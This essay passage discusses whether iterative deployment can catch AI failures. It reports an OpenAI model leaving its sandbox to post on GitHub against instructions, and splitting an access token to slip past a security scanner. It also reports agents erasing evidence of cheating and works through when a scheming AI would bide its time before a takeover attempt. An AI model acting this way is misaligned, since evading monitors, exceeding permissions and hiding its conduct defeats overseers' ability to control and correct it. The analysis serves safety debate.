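OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an attempt to learn from small failures. The company had trained an internal model to work on hard problems for long periods without help, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI tested the model, then let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. It behaved badly in ways the tests had not detected.

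This was the model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish results on GitHub, against its instructions. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the computer that graded them. A security scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the attempt. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model said, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

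OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, since each step may look harmless by itself. It gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before running. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

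People who favour iteration can cite much of this episode in support of their view. Limited use exposed failures that testing had missed, OpenAI could still withdraw the model, and the lessons improved its safeguards. OpenAI also says that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use.

Supporters of the argument can point out that the problem appeared because the model was more capable. Earlier models had stopped at such barriers, so this is a mild example of the problems that Yudkowsky says appear only at higher levels of capability. The existing tests missed it, and the model had already acted outside its sandbox before the pause. Pausing worked because the model had no apparent ability to prevent it.

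Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, praises OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the failures candidly. But he argues that iteration works only if developers use it to find and fix the underlying problem. In his view, OpenAI mostly got better at catching the model's attempts and did little to reduce its tendency to make them. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the main fault, because the model knowingly worked around the scanner.

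Mowshowitz's criticism is persuasive, though OpenAI did not publish how often the retrained model attempted forbidden actions, so outsiders can't tell how much its behaviour improved. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face earlier the same month, so the lessons from one system had not prevented a much more serious failure elsewhere in the company. Both incidents were recoverable, so neither can show whether iteration would work if a failure were unrecoverable.

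### What the disagreement turns on

The argument depends partly on whether small failures resemble the fatal one. If the same tendency leads a model to cheat on a coding task today and to seize control of computers later, then studying the cheating should help prevent the takeover. In an Anthropic experiment, a model rewarded for cheating went on to attack simulated systems, which gives some support to this idea. But even if the failures share a cause, developers might train a model to stop cheating in situations they can check without changing what it would do in situations they can't.

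Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. The main warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The comparison shows that many successful tests can be a poor guide to very different conditions, but not that the conditions for a more capable AI will be that different. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably ask what evidence would persuade Yudkowsky and Soares that the conditions won't be.

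People also disagree about whether a capable system would reveal its flaws early. In the comment that started the later argument, Marks suggests that AIs may begin to deceive people before they can do it well, which would give developers time to respond. The internal OpenAI model fits this hope, since it announced what it was doing. Some of the Hugging Face agents fit it less well because they tried to erase evidence of their cheating, although they were still caught.

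A system that planned ahead might have a reason to wait. Suppose that an attempt to take over has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 95% chance later. If the system cares only about eventual success, trying now is better only if

0.10 > 0.95q

where q is the chance that a system with the same goals will still be running later. So the system would reveal itself early only if q were below about 10.5%. Live learning could affect this in either direction. If updates kept changing the system's goals, q might be low, and an early, clumsy attempt would be more likely. If the goals survived each update, waiting would be the better plan. Current incidents provide little evidence about this, because the agents mostly seem to have been trying to finish the task in front of them.

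An early warning helps only if people respond to it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people will get used to escape attempts as AIs gradually become better at them. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 count against the strongest version of this prediction. But *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also from the supplement, adds that a warning is of little use to people who don't know how to fix the problem. A developer that can't find the underlying cause may have to choose between patching the symptoms and abandoning the model, as OpenAI did with the one it stopped training in September.

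The remaining crux is whether harm stays reversible long enough for people to act. One commenter treats this as a problem of control: a system fails when it drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. For an AI system, people need

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop it < time until the harm is permanent

Better ways to inspect a model's internal workings could help staff notice failures sooner. Another commenter hopes that such methods will turn some critical failures into ordinary ones by catching them in time to correct them. Smaller updates with longer pauses between them could also help, if staff use the extra time to check what changed.

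In OpenAI's September incident, the left side of this inequality came to nearly three hours, most of it after a person had acknowledged the alert. That was fast enough to deal with a few questions sent to another company's chatbot, but too slow for the long-running model's GitHub post. OpenAI closed that post quickly but could not undo its effects. It found that other people had already seen the post, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it.
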